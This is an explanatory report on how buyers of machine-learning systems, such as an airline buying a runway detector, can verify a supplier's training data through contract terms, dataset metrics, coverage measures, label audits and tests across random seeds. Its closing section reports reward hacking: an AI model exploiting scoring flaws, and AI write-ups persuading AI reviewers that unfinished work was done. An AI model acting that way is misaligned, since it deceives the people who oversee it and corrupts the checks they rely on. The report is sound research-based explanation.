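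The manual appears to be still in force in late 2026. DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page from the Pentagon's operational test office, lists it as one of five manuals under a parent instruction. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, kept by the department's university for procurement staff, has entries up to April 2026 and records no replacement for that instruction. The log is weaker evidence because it doesn't list the manual. There is no sign that the manual has been cancelled, although the administration has renamed the department the Department of War.

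### How the contract limits verification

DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why access to the training data has to be settled early. DoD policy requires staff to verify and validate data used for its decisions, and then to accredit it for a specific use, which they can do only with data they can see. The contract determines how much of the training data and its labels the government may see, and therefore how much it can verify. There is little difficulty if the government supplied the data.

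The hardest case is synthetic data from the supplier, which comes from a simulator or another program instead of a camera or sensor. Suppliers may be reluctant to share it because they regard it as valuable intellectual property, and according to the guidebook, testing then becomes more extensive and takes longer. Testers have experience checking simulations of physical systems, but a learned model responds to different features of its input, such as how a particular simulator draws runways. Synthetic data is also quick to produce, so the training set may change often, and each change requires a new check.

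People in machine learning usually want training data to be representative, meaning statistically similar to the data the model will process in use. The guidebook argues that this may be the wrong goal for systems that must work in very rare events, because a representative set contains few examples of them. In the constructed example, 10,000 images in the same proportions as the airline's approaches would include only about 50 of a wet runway in low sun. A supplier could sensibly add 1,000 more of these, although the set would then no longer match normal flying. The buyer needs to know why the proportions differ before treating the difference as a fault.

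Developers are most likely to use synthetic data for these rare events. The buyer may therefore see thousands of photographs of routine approaches but none of the generated images meant to prepare the model for dangerous ones. An airline that can get only part of a collection would do better to ask for the synthetic part first.

Development records are useful even without the training data. The guidebook suggests that a history of the model's performance during development can indicate how it will behave in untested conditions, and perhaps reduce the number of tests needed. It also recommends contracting for diagnostic instruments that show how the system reached its decisions. A system that passes a test for the wrong reason may not pass under other conditions. Suppliers have no obligation to keep or share any of this unless the contract requires it.

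To price access to the training data, the guidebook proposes inviting bids with different levels of data sharing and having testers advise on how much time and money each level would save. Suppose the hypothetical supplier asks $2.0 million for the detector alone and $2.3 million with a right to inspect the training images. If each additional test approach costs the airline $1,500, inspection pays for itself once it saves 200 approaches. The guidebook has no data on how many tests access saves, so the airline's engineers would have to estimate this. Inspection would also be worth buying if it revealed a problem that requires more tests.

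### What civilian agencies ask for and what they have got

Civilian agencies follow a looser policy, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after 3 April 2025, and to later renewals of older contracts. It does not apply to AI bought as a component of a national security system, so a navy buying a weapon would have to consult defence policy instead.

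M-25-22 emphasizes testing more than access to training data. Agencies must test proposed systems before award to the greatest extent practicable. Contracts must let them monitor performance regularly, using data they have defined and kept from the vendor. The vendor must give them the access and time to finish an independent evaluation. If the agency lets the vendor run the tests, it must supervise closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, where practicable. Contracts must also describe the vendor's test procedures and may not stop an agency from sharing those procedures, or the results, internally.

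The memo is much weaker on the supplier's training data, which it does not require any vendor to disclose. It encourages agencies to prioritise documentation that makes a system easier to understand, and suggests giving credit in a competition to vendors with good records of their development decisions or open licences for their datasets. Most of its data provisions protect the government's own information, for example by prohibiting vendors from using non-public agency data to train commercial models without consent.

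The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared this guidance with agencies' experience in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (GAO-26-107859, 2026). The report examines 13 purchases and 44 related contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. Four purchases were at the Department of Defense, four at the Department of Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at GSA. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so the findings do not give government-wide rates. All of the contracts predate the memo, so the findings cannot be used to judge whether it works.

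Officials at all four agencies and the Department of Commerce told the auditors that they had trouble with data ownership and intellectual property. Some with more established programmes thought the government should care more about owning data than about acquiring algorithms. Staff at Maven, a military programme that analyses images to identify potential targets, struggled to decide which rights they needed, and still wanted more training after a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme staff and contracting officers. Maven's early contracts also lacked clear requirements, so officials could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. Later contracts had more specific data terms, and the programme began awarding small contracts to several vendors to test their products before committing to larger ones.

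The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share the outputs of a model that assessed disaster damage from aerial images with other federal and state agencies, because it had not obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract. FEMA's officials also found that the model had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected errors on images from regions other than those used in training. Just knowing which regions the training images came from helped them see where to look for failures. But they did not document what they had learned for other FEMA staff using the same contract. The department has since retired the system.

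All five agencies also reported difficulties with testing. In another FEMA project, which used AI to help communities plan for disasters, staff met a deadline by using an existing contract whose terms did not let them require the vendor to test the system after award. GAO recommended that the four purchasing agencies collect and share lessons from AI purchases, including useful contract clauses, and all four agreed. The examples mostly concern outputs, requirements and testing, and do not show whether buyers who inspected a supplier's training data made better decisions.

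Recent drafts of GSA's language-model clause suggest that even a large buyer has difficulty obtaining more. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* reports that the March 2026 draft would have required contractors to disclose their training methods. By June, a new draft had exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). An airline buying one detector has less bargaining power than GSA with a large supplier, though it may be an important customer to a small one.

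### Terms a buyer can negotiate

US defence contracts include a list of the data and documents that the supplier must hand over. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, proposes adding an AI development plan to this list. The plan consists of five kinds of document, covering the reasons for using AI, best practices, measurements, readiness for testing, and classes of example that are missing or rare. In it, the supplier reports, among other things, where the training data came from, whether it is real or synthetic, whether there is enough of it and whether an outsider will review it. Nagy developed the plan from a mock-up of a project with two delivery robots. A supplier can report all of this fully and still have poor data, so the buyer also needs somebody who can judge the answers.

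If the deliverables include the data itself, the buyer can check it at leisure and return to it after an incident. The contract should state who may use the data, for which purposes and for how long, because a copy is of limited use if the airline cannot show it to an outside laboratory. Having the files does not prove that the supplier trained the delivered model on them. Retraining won't settle this, since the same training inputs can, as DoD notes, produce different models on different runs. A supplier can reduce the doubt by recording a cryptographic hash when training starts, which is a short code calculated from the files that will almost certainly change if anyone alters them. A matching hash shows that the files have not changed since then, but the link between them and the model still depends on the supplier's training logs.

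**Inspection on the supplier's premises.** The buyer's engineers examine the data on the supplier's computers and take away only notes and totals. They can count wet runways, recheck labels and read the training logs without removing any trade secrets. This works best if they are allowed to run their own searches, because otherwise they see only what the supplier selects. The main weakness is that new questions can arise after the visit. If the constructed detector failed on a resurfaced runway two years later, the airline would want to search the data for tyre marks, which nobody had considered during the visit. The contract should therefore give the buyer a right to return after an incident and require the supplier to keep the data until then.

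An independent laboratory can receive material that the buyer and supplier will not show each other. In the constructed example, it could compare the supplier's training images with the airline's own recordings and report any duplicates without showing either company the other's files. It could also keep a sealed copy of the training data and release it after an accident or if the supplier went out of business. However, the buyer gets answers only to the questions it asked and has to trust the laboratory's skill and independence. Manual 5000.101 also provides for a "trusted agent", but that agent helps develop and maintain test datasets, so having one doesn't mean that anyone has audited the training data.

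A supplier can warrant that it had the right to use its images, or that none of its test images appeared in training. If the warranty is false, the buyer may be able to end the contract or claim damages. For language models, OMB tells agencies to make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, which supports termination if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. A warranty gives the supplier a reason to check its records, but it is not evidence about the data, and damages would not help an aircraft crew that had followed a misplaced outline. Warranties are weakest for pretrained models, because a careful supplier will promise only what it knows, and it may know little about the data used in pretraining.

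Test results apply to a particular set of weights, so the buyer has to know when the supplier changes them. M-25-22 recommends that agencies consider requiring notice of new AI features or components. It also encourages them to make vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version, and return to the old version if the new one falls short. A useful notice would give the new version number and identify any data added or removed, including synthetic data. The buyer can detect unannounced changes by comparing hashes of the weights. Neither the notice nor the hash shows whether the new version is safer, so the buyer would have to test again. Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the notice. When GAO surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, three did not know whether their systems would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's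 guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

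## Measuring training data against the intended use

A buyer with the training data, or with counts it trusts, still needs a standard to measure them against. A navigation database might be required to include every runway and taxiway in France, and a reviewer can check it against a list. No list of every possible photograph of a runway exists, so *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) replaces strict completeness with a statistical criterion. Under this criterion, a sample is representative if its key features have the same distribution as in the actual population.

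Picard's team, from French aerospace, rail and automotive companies, wants three experts to write a dataset's requirements together, and tried out its process on a system that reads railway signals. One expert knows the conditions of use and is responsible for representativeness, another knows how the camera and image compression affect the data, and the third knows machine learning and watches for mistakes such as putting frames from the same video in both the training and test sets. Even so, the team calls the relation between a dataset's properties and the finished system's behaviour notoriously hard to establish. For example, a reviewer can easily check that 5% of the images show a wet runway, but would struggle to explain why 5% is enough.

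### Primary and secondary attributes

Nagy's two measurements count attributes, which are the pieces of information in an example that an algorithm can learn from. In a runway image, the threshold stripes and approach lights are attributes. The function should rely on primary attributes in normal operation. Secondary attributes are a backup for when primary ones are unavailable, and a project can add tertiary ones.

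An attribute can be unavailable for two reasons. Missing data results from a fault. For example, if a sensor reports a ship moving at 1,000 knots, the system rejects the value and leaves the field blank. Sparse data occurs when the equipment works but has nothing to measure, as when a radar has no target to reflect its signal, and the system usually enters a zero. Nagy's own test software treated both as no input, which loses information because an empty radar screen is some evidence that no target is nearby and a blank field indicates only a fault. Nagy wants the requirements to state what proportion of training examples should have such gaps, instead of leaving it to the developer or to chance.

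Nagy distinguishes three "modalities" of training data because gaps are harder to reproduce in some than in others:

- In Modality 1, several sources each supply their own attributes, so software can drop a faulty source and keep the rest.
- In Modality 2, all the attributes come from one source, such as a camera. A blur can degrade many of them at once, and software cannot simply leave out the part that failed.
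- Modality 3 combines the two and is the hardest to reproduce realistically.

The constructed runway detector uses Modality 2 data, so somebody has to look at each image and record which attributes it shows. Labelling 20,000 images for ten attributes takes 200,000 judgements, although a random sample would be enough to estimate how common each attribute is. Nagy also warns against counting the same information twice. The two corners of a smile move together, so they count as one attribute. The examples should also be independent of each other, because 2,000 frames from ten landings contain much less information about runways than the same number from 2,000 landings.

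### The Training Set Alignment Test

The Training Set Alignment Test (TSAT) compares each attribute's importance with its frequency in the training set. Before collecting data, the project ranks the attributes by their importance to the mission. The most important gets the highest grade, m, the next gets m − 1, and so on. Once the training set exists, the project grades the attributes again on the same scale, this time by how many examples contain each one. The TSAT score is a percentage that measures how well the two sets of grades agree. Nagy's 2021 paper describes a score below 25% as extremely poor and recommends rejecting anything below 50%. In 2022 Nagy suggested that a project might reasonably expect more than 50%, or even 75%.

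Nagy compares the calculation to a matched filter, a signal-processing technique that multiplies a received signal by the expected one and adds up the products. The natural reading is a normalised product. If a_i is an attribute's importance grade and b_i its frequency grade, the score is

α = 100 × Σ a_i b_i / Σ a_i².

A perfect match gives 100%, but a complete mismatch also gives a high score, as this constructed example for the runway detector shows.

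| Attribute (constructed example) | Importance grade | Share of images | Frequency grade | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway outline, fully visible | 5 | 80% | 1 | 5 |
| Threshold stripes | 4 | 85% | 2 | 8 |
| Centreline | 3 | 90% | 3 | 9 |
| Approach lights | 2 | 98% | 4 | 8 |
| Tyre marks | 1 | 100% | 5 | 5 |

The frequency ranking is exactly the reverse of the importance ranking. The products add up to 35 and the squares of the importance grades add up to 55, so the score is 64%, which passes.

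Adding attributes does not fix this. For n attributes with grades from 1 to n, a reversed ranking scores (n + 2)/(2n + 1), which is always more than half. A random ranking scores 82% on average for five attributes and 79% for ten, so it would usually meet the 75% standard too. The procedure also allows a scale longer than the list of attributes, which can raise these scores further. If the five attributes had grades from 13 to 17, the reversed ranking would score 98%. On this reading, the score can fall below 50% only if some of the most frequent attributes are not among those the project ranked as important, so the 50% mark cannot detect a training set that has the right attributes in the wrong order.

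A buyer could test the order with a rank correlation, a standard statistic that is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The constructed dataset would score −1.

Changing the formula would not fix a deeper problem, the assumption that important attributes should occur most often. Nagy argues that algorithms learn by repetition, so a face-recognition program will handle different noses badly if few of its training examples contain variations in noses. But that example is about variation, and TSAT counts only occurrence. An attribute that appears in every image gets the top frequency grade even if it always looks the same. If every runway in the constructed supplier's images had approach lights, and the project had ranked the lights as important, the test would count this in the dataset's favour even though the detector would never have seen a runway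 without them.

The ranking has some value even without the score, because the project team has to write down what the function is supposed to rely on before seeing what the supplier has collected. The supplier can also provide the frequencies without handing over any images, which may help if the contract limits the buyer's access.

### Source to Attribute Ratios

Nagy's second measurement, Source to Attribute Ratios (StAR-n), compares the groups of attributes instead of the individual ones. The n is the number of groups, so a project with primary and secondary attributes uses StAR-2. For each class, meaning each answer the algorithm can give, the developer calculates two ratios:

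σ = number of primary attributes / number of all attributes

δ = number of primary instances / number of all instances

The developer plots σ and δ on a ten-by-ten grid that the project has already coloured green, yellow and red. A class in the green zone needs only the ordinary evidence: the mix of training examples, the algorithm's success rates and the TSAT result. In the yellow zone, the developer must also justify why the lower-priority attributes can still handle the unexpected. A red result doesn't disqualify the data, but the developer must also explain how somebody or something will supervise the algorithm when unexpected events occur.

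The grid has three guidelines. Primary attributes should occur in more examples than secondary ones, and secondary in more than tertiary. Every group should appear in the training data. A group with less than 5% of the attributes should probably be merged into another, since it will have very few examples. When the primary and secondary groups are about the same size, Nagy suggests running about twice as many simulations for the primary group.

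Each project colours the grid according to its own operational needs, so two projects could put the same dataset in different zones. A buyer should agree on the colours before seeing the results. The definition of δ also needs settling, because most examples contain both primary and secondary attributes. If every example with at least one primary attribute counted as a primary instance, δ would be close to 1 for almost any sensible dataset. One of Nagy's illustrations has equal numbers of primary and secondary attributes but more primary ones in the training set, which suggests that δ counts how often the attributes occur.

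Nagy presents TSAT as a measure of quality and StAR-n as one of quantity. But both use only rankings and ratios, so a dataset of 100 examples gets the same results as one of a million with the same proportions. StAR-n can indicate that a class has too few secondary attributes relative to primary ones, but not that there are too few examples altogether.

### The sandbox results

Nagy tried both measurements in a sandbox mock-up of the delivery-robot project. The algorithms had to use 17 attributes to recognise five classes of activity, including loading robots onto trucks, unloading them and delivering packages. A random generator produced 15,000 simulated examples in which some attributes were unavailable. The truck-loading class scored 80% on TSAT in the 2021 paper and 8.3 out of 10 in the 2022 paper. On the StAR-n grid, two classes fell in the green zone, two in the yellow and one in the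 red.

LT has ten attributes. If the score is a normalised product with grades from 1 to 10, a random ranking scores 79% on average, and a score of 80% corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.07. Such a weak correlation doesn't fit well with Nagy's remark that the bars for importance and frequency are fairly equal in height, so Nagy may have used a stricter formula. Anyone who receives a TSAT score should also ask for the two rankings and the formula.

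The sandbox paper also counts the combinations of attributes that might be available, to show that developers cannot cover them all and must set priorities, but its totals are wrong. The numbers of combinations for LT are 560, 210, 30 and 1, which add up to 801. The printed total is 821 because it also includes the three columns that list the numbers of attributes (5, 5 and 10). The totals for the other four classes contain the same error. The five printed totals add up to 9,435, but the paper gives 9,580. The correct sum of the combinations is 9,331.

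Even the correct sum counts many combinations repeatedly. The 560 comes from choosing two of the five primary attributes to keep (10 ways) and then any three of the remaining eight (56 ways). Those three can include more primary attributes, so the same set of five can be counted more than once. In the LT row, a set with exactly three primary attributes appears four times, and the set of all five primary attributes appears 26 times. That row has only 226 different sets, and there are 1,483 for all five classes.

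The 15,000 simulations would therefore have provided about ten examples of each set if the generator had spread them evenly. Nagy's larger point still holds, because attributes also take different values and nobody can simulate every value. But the count does not show that a developer must ration examples just to cover every set of attributes.

A more serious gap is that the paper does not compare the scores with the algorithms' performance. An obvious test would have been to build several training sets with different scores, train the same algorithm on each and see whether the higher-scoring sets gave fewer errors. The sandbox showed only that a developer can calculate the two measurements on simulated data, although Nagy concludes that it proved the quality and quantity of training data can be assessed. Nagy's 2022 paper proposes a table of success rates for examples with only primary attributes,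 mostly primary ones, mostly secondary ones and so on. Filling in that table for training sets with different scores would supply the missing comparison.

Without such a comparison, a buyer has no basis for treating 50%, 75% or a green square as a safety threshold. Even so, Nagy's 2022 list of 14 development tasks includes TSAT and StAR-n (tasks 5 and 6) at every one of its five levels of rigour except the lowest. A level of rigour is the set of analysis and test tasks that a safety standard demands for a given function.

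### Combinatorial coverage

Accidents often involve several conditions at once. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, give the example of a camera that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. In another, a car's sensors missed street signs, lane markings and even pedestrians because of the car's angle, the rain and the direction of the sun. A dataset could include many white trucks and many bright skies without ever showing them together.

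Researchers at the US standards institute NIST and at Virginia Tech measure this with combinatorial coverage, which they adapted from software testing. They pick a number t, list every combination of values for every group of t conditions, and calculate the share of those combinations that appears at least once in the data. Suppose the hypothetical supplier has 1,000 images and records three conditions, each with two values.

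| Surface (constructed example) | Sun | Approach lights | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | High | On | 700 |
| Dry | Low | On | 200 |
| Wet | High | On | 99 |
| Dry | High | Off | 1 |

All six single values occur, so coverage for t = 1 is 100%. The images include nine of the 12 possible pairs of values, or 75%. The missing pairs are wet with low sun, wet with lights off, and low sun with lights off. The images include four of the eight possible triples, or 50%.

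The list of missing combinations is more useful to a buyer than the percentage because it shows where to test first or what to exclude from the envelope. Producing the list takes little work once each image's conditions are recorded. NIST (2016) offers a free tool for calculating coverage.

The same idea can compare two datasets. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) uses the difference between the combinations in two datasets to help predict how a model trained on one will perform on the other. Suppose the hypothetical airline's recordings include dry and wet runways, each with high and low sun, and always with the lights on. These recordings contain eight pairs of conditions. The supplier's images include all of them except wet with low sun, so an eighth of the pairs in the airline's data are new to the model. *Systematic Training and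 Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) used coverage to choose test sets of handwritten digits that were especially hard for models.

Coverage is limited as a measure of training data because it ignores how many examples contain each combination of inputs. In ordinary software, one test with the right combination is often enough to expose a fault, because the program does the same thing every time. A model learns from repetition, so one example may barely affect its weights. In the constructed dataset, the single image of a dry runway with lights off counts as much toward coverage as the 900 images of a dry runway with lights on.

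Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often each combination occurs, and tested how an uneven distribution affects several classical machine-learning algorithms on an open-source dataset. Performance sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the data became more uneven, and adding more data did not necessarily remove the effect. Methods that estimate each feature's importance failed to predict which imbalances would affect performance.

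This pilot study used one dataset and estimated "importance" statistically, whereas TSAT uses a judgement about the mission. It is still the closest available test of Nagy's assumption that frequency should follow importance, and its results do not support a simple rule of that kind.

Coverage also depends on the list of conditions, so it cannot reveal a gap in something nobody recorded, such as tyre marks. Coarse categories raise the result, so a supplier who divides visibility into "good" and "poor" will find it easier to reach 100% than one who uses four bands.

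### Comparing the mix and the amount

Coverage doesn't measure whether each kind of example is as common in the training data as it is in service. A simple measure of this distance is to add up the absolute differences between each kind's share of the training data and its share in use, then halve the total. If 10% of the hypothetical supplier's images show wet runways, compared with 30% of the airline's approaches, the distance is 0.2. The distance ranges from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for datasets with nothing in common.

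More elaborate scores work on many variables at once. *MDAS* (2022) proposes one that compares the averages of two samples and how their variables vary together. Its purpose is to detect unlucky splits between training and test data, but a buyer could use the same kind of score to compare training data with data recorded in service.

An overall score like this gives little weight to rare cases. For the constructed airline, leaving out all training images of approaches to a wet runway with the sun low ahead changes the distance by only 0.005. A supplier who deliberately added many such images would get a worse score. The buyer therefore has to compare the proportions category by category.

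The amount of data needs a separate check. The usual method is a learning curve: developers train the same kind of model on larger and larger parts of the data and plot the accuracy. Koshute, Zook and McCulloh (2021), in *Recommending Training Set Sizes for Classification*, did this for 20 public datasets and five kinds of model, and fitted curves of the form

accuracy = α − βx^γ,

where x is the number of training examples and γ is negative. With α = 0.98, β = 2 and γ = −0.5, for instance, accuracy would be 94% with 2,500 examples, 96% with 10,000 and 97% with 40,000. Each fourfold increase halves the remaining gap to 98%.

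Koshute and colleagues recommend between 3,000 and 30,000 examples, depending on the numbers of classes and features. That range doesn't apply to the runway detector, because their datasets had at most 80 features, far fewer than a photograph has pixels, and they counted a training set as sufficient if accuracy came within five percentage points of the best achievable. For a function that may fail dangerously only once in 1,000 uses, five percentage points would be 50 times the permitted rate. But if a supplier's own curve is still rising steeply at the full size of its dataset, the model would probably benefit from more data. A flat curve only means that more data of the same kind won't help much.

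University of York's *Data suitability* points out that neither the quantity nor the variety of training data guarantees that a system for detecting pedestrians from a car will behave safely. Developers also have to know which relevant content is scarce in the data, such as pedestrians wearing shorts, because the model is more likely to fail on it.

### Estimating wrong labels

All these counts depend on the labels being correct. The most direct way to estimate the label error rate is to draw a random sample, have qualified people label it again without seeing the original labels, and settle the disagreements. Suppose the hypothetical airline rechecks 600 of the supplier's 20,000 images this way and finds 12 misplaced outlines. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 3.5%. The full dataset would have about 400 wrong labels, and plausibly between 200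 and 700.

Reviewers miss errors too, but if two people check the same images independently, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds ten errors, the other finds nine, and six are the same. The first reviewer caught six of the second's nine, or two thirds. If the first reviewer caught two thirds of all errors, there are about 15 in total. Together they found 13, so about two remain. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, such as outlines on hazy images where the edge of the runway is hard to see.

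An average error rate can also hide a high error rate in a small group of images. If one image in 200 shows a wet runway in low sun, a random sample of 600 would include only about three such images. The full dataset of 20,000 would include about 100, so it makes more sense for the airline to check all of the images of this kind and use the random sample for the rest.

Developers can use a model to find suspicious labels. They divide the data into parts, train a model on all but one part and use it to predict the labels of the part left out. After repeating this for each part, they inspect the examples where the model predicted a different label with high confidence. This usually finds more errors per hour than random checking. The error rate among the inspected examples is not an estimate for the whole dataset, because developers chose those examples for their suspicious labels.

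The method works poorly when annotators make the same mistake consistently. If the hypothetical supplier's annotators always included the paved area before the threshold as part of the runway, a model trained on their labels would do the same, and there would be no disagreement between the model and the labels to inspect. *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, DataEval's guide to a set of data-checking tools, explains more generally that random noise averages out in a large dataset but systematic bias does not. To find a consistent mistake, reviewers need a written definition of the correct label and, where possible, an independent source. For runways, they could calculate the expected outline from the runway's surveyed position and the aircraft's recorded position.

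### What EASA's research project found

The most thorough trial of such methods for aviation is MLEAP, a two-year project that Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out for EASA. The final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (EASA, 2024), gives the contractors' views and doesn't bind the agency. The contractors identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, and sorted more than 80 publications and tools by those factors. The factors fall into three groups: technical requirements, the development process, and other aspects of data quality.

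The team then tested the methods that seemed applicable, first on small practice datasets, then on larger ones that its members knew well, and finally on aviation data. The aviation applications were transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage such as dents and lightning strikes on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

The team found the results encouraging overall, and few methods failed badly enough to dismiss. But most were designed for other purposes, and none could isolate a single factor or even a subset of the factors. A poor result might come from a gap in the envelope, a flaw in the collection process or bad labels, and you couldn't tell which from the number alone. Every method needed careful analysis by experts, and none was sufficient on its own. The methods gave useful information about images and tables of numbers, but not about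 speech.

The contractors recommend relying on both the operating envelope and the trained model. Developers can use the envelope to specify what data they need before collecting any, and the trained model's errors to decide what to change afterwards. A single percentage for "data quality" is therefore of little use to a buyer without the analysis behind it.

Later tools still require judgement. DataEval's tools calculate whether a dataset is balanced and how well it covers the range of inputs, but according to the guide, assessing representativeness takes both metadata analysis and the user's knowledge of the field.

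MLEAP's reliance on the trained model points to a limit that better data measurements cannot remove. Alignment scores, coverage and label-error rates describe a dataset, so they are the same for any two models trained on it. The supplier in the constructed example could train two detectors on the same images from different random starting weights. One might find the runway by its outline, and the other by the approach lights. A reviewer with every image, all correctly labelled, could not tell from the data which detector the airline had received.

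## Unwanted effects of training that the data does not show

The same images can produce detectors that depend on different things, so even inspecting all the data does not settle the part of Nagy's condition that concerns the "negative side effects" of training.

### Two meanings of "negative side effect"

Nagy uses the term "side effect" for any harmful result of the training process. Nagy borrowed it from research on agents (programs that choose actions to reach a goal), where it has a narrower meaning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose reward depends only on moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over because the objective gives the vase no value, and more data would not change that. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) likewise lists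 negative side effects under the problem of giving an AI system the right goals.

Only Nagy's meaning of "side effect" is much use for a classifier or a detector. The constructed runway detector can draw its outline in the wrong place, but it takes no actions that could disturb its surroundings. A controller trained by reinforcement learning can have side effects in both senses, because it makes a sequence of choices in a changing environment. As DoD explains, it has no known correct output for each input to learn from, so its developers give it a reward instead. Suppose a controller taxis aircraft to the gate and earns more reward for arriving sooner. It might use so much thrust that the exhaust knocks over equipment behind the aircraft. The fault is in the reward, so better pictures of taxiways would not fix it.

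Fixing the reward is hard because designers cannot list every "vase". Amodei and colleagues therefore consider a general penalty on the distance d(s_t, s_0) between the current state of the environment and its initial state. An agent with that penalty would resist every change, including changes that people make. Designers could instead penalize the difference between the current state and the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. But doing nothing is not always safe, for instance when a robot is holding a heavy box or an aircraft is halfway across a runway. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, point out that the agent's model of the world may also leave out the things it damages.

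In *Sufficiency of training data*, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy asks developers to demonstrate that training mitigates negative side effects. A buyer who copies that requirement into a contract should specify which meaning of "side effects" applies. Otherwise the supplier of a detector could truthfully answer that it does not physically disturb its surroundings.

### Reliance on irrelevant cues

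Training lowers the loss by using any pattern that goes with the right label, even one unrelated to the task. Sometimes an irrelevant cue is the best predictor in the data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, so it carried information that might not be visible in the lesion itself. Any accurate model would have used the ink, which would be absent in a clinic where the model gives the first opinion. A buyer with access to the images could have noticed the ink.

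In other cases the data contain everything a model needs to do the task properly, but a shortcut works equally well. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, a language model, and adapted each 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 models were about equally good, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's. The team then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. A model that ignored gender would show no difference on average.

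The correlation between these differences and the actual share of women in each profession in the US ranged from 0.3 for some models to 0.7 for others, although the models differed only in their random seeds. A seed is a number that sets the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A model's accuracy was a poor guide to how much it relied on gender, as the rank correlation between the two was only 0.21.

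### Models that score alike and behave differently

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same error on the standard test. Nothing in the procedure selects the models that will also work elsewhere, so the model the buyer gets depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed.

To measure this, they trained 50 image classifiers of the same design (ResNet-50) on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. Average accuracy on the standard test was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the standard test did not predict which models would be most accurate on the pixelated images. Pairs of models gave different labels to 16% of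 the standard images and to 51% of a set that showed objects in unusual settings.

Larger models first trained on a much bigger collection did better, averaging 55.5% accuracy on the pixelated images. Their accuracy still varied far more on some altered images than on the standard test. With reduced contrast, for example, the standard deviation was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.1. Ten models for detecting eye disease showed the same pattern. The probabilities from two of them were equally trustworthy for images from the four camera types in the training data, but clearly differed in trustworthiness for a fifth type.

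The problem also occurs in more recent systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model to 460 hours of recordings six times, each with a different random seed. The six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings of the same kind, but by up to 8.57 points on a public collection of other voices. The seed with the lowest error rate on the first test had the highest on the second. All six runs began from identical weights, so the differences must have come from smaller things, such as the order of the training examples. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech weakened the seed's effect on gaps between groups of speakers but did not remove it.

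Seeds sometimes matter less. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared language models from three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median disagreement was 0.02, and 90% of disagreements were 0.16 or lower. The models disagreed more on phenomena where accuracy was low, which fits the pattern in the other experiments.

A certificate covers one set of weights, so the spread across seeds is not a failure rate. But the spread makes the standard score a poor guide to which model to deliver. If the hypothetical supplier trained 20 detectors and delivered the one with the best standard score, that choice would not favour a detector that works on wet runways.

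### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision. Similarly, if the constructed taxiing controller earned a point for every second on the centreline, it could stay where it is and never reach the gate.

An early example of this problem dates from around 1983, when a learning program called Eurisko gave its highest rating to a rule that only claimed partial credit for other rules' work, according to the encyclopedia entry *Reward hacking*. In 2016, Clark and Amodei described a reinforcement-learned boat in a racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20%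 more than human players on average.

Language models that write and run code now do this in more complicated ways. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a broader set. The model could see the scoring program in the first set, which may explain the difference. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI write-ups that convinced AI reviewers that work had been done when it had not, sometimes even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of the behaviour this training was teaching, according to the commentary *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*.

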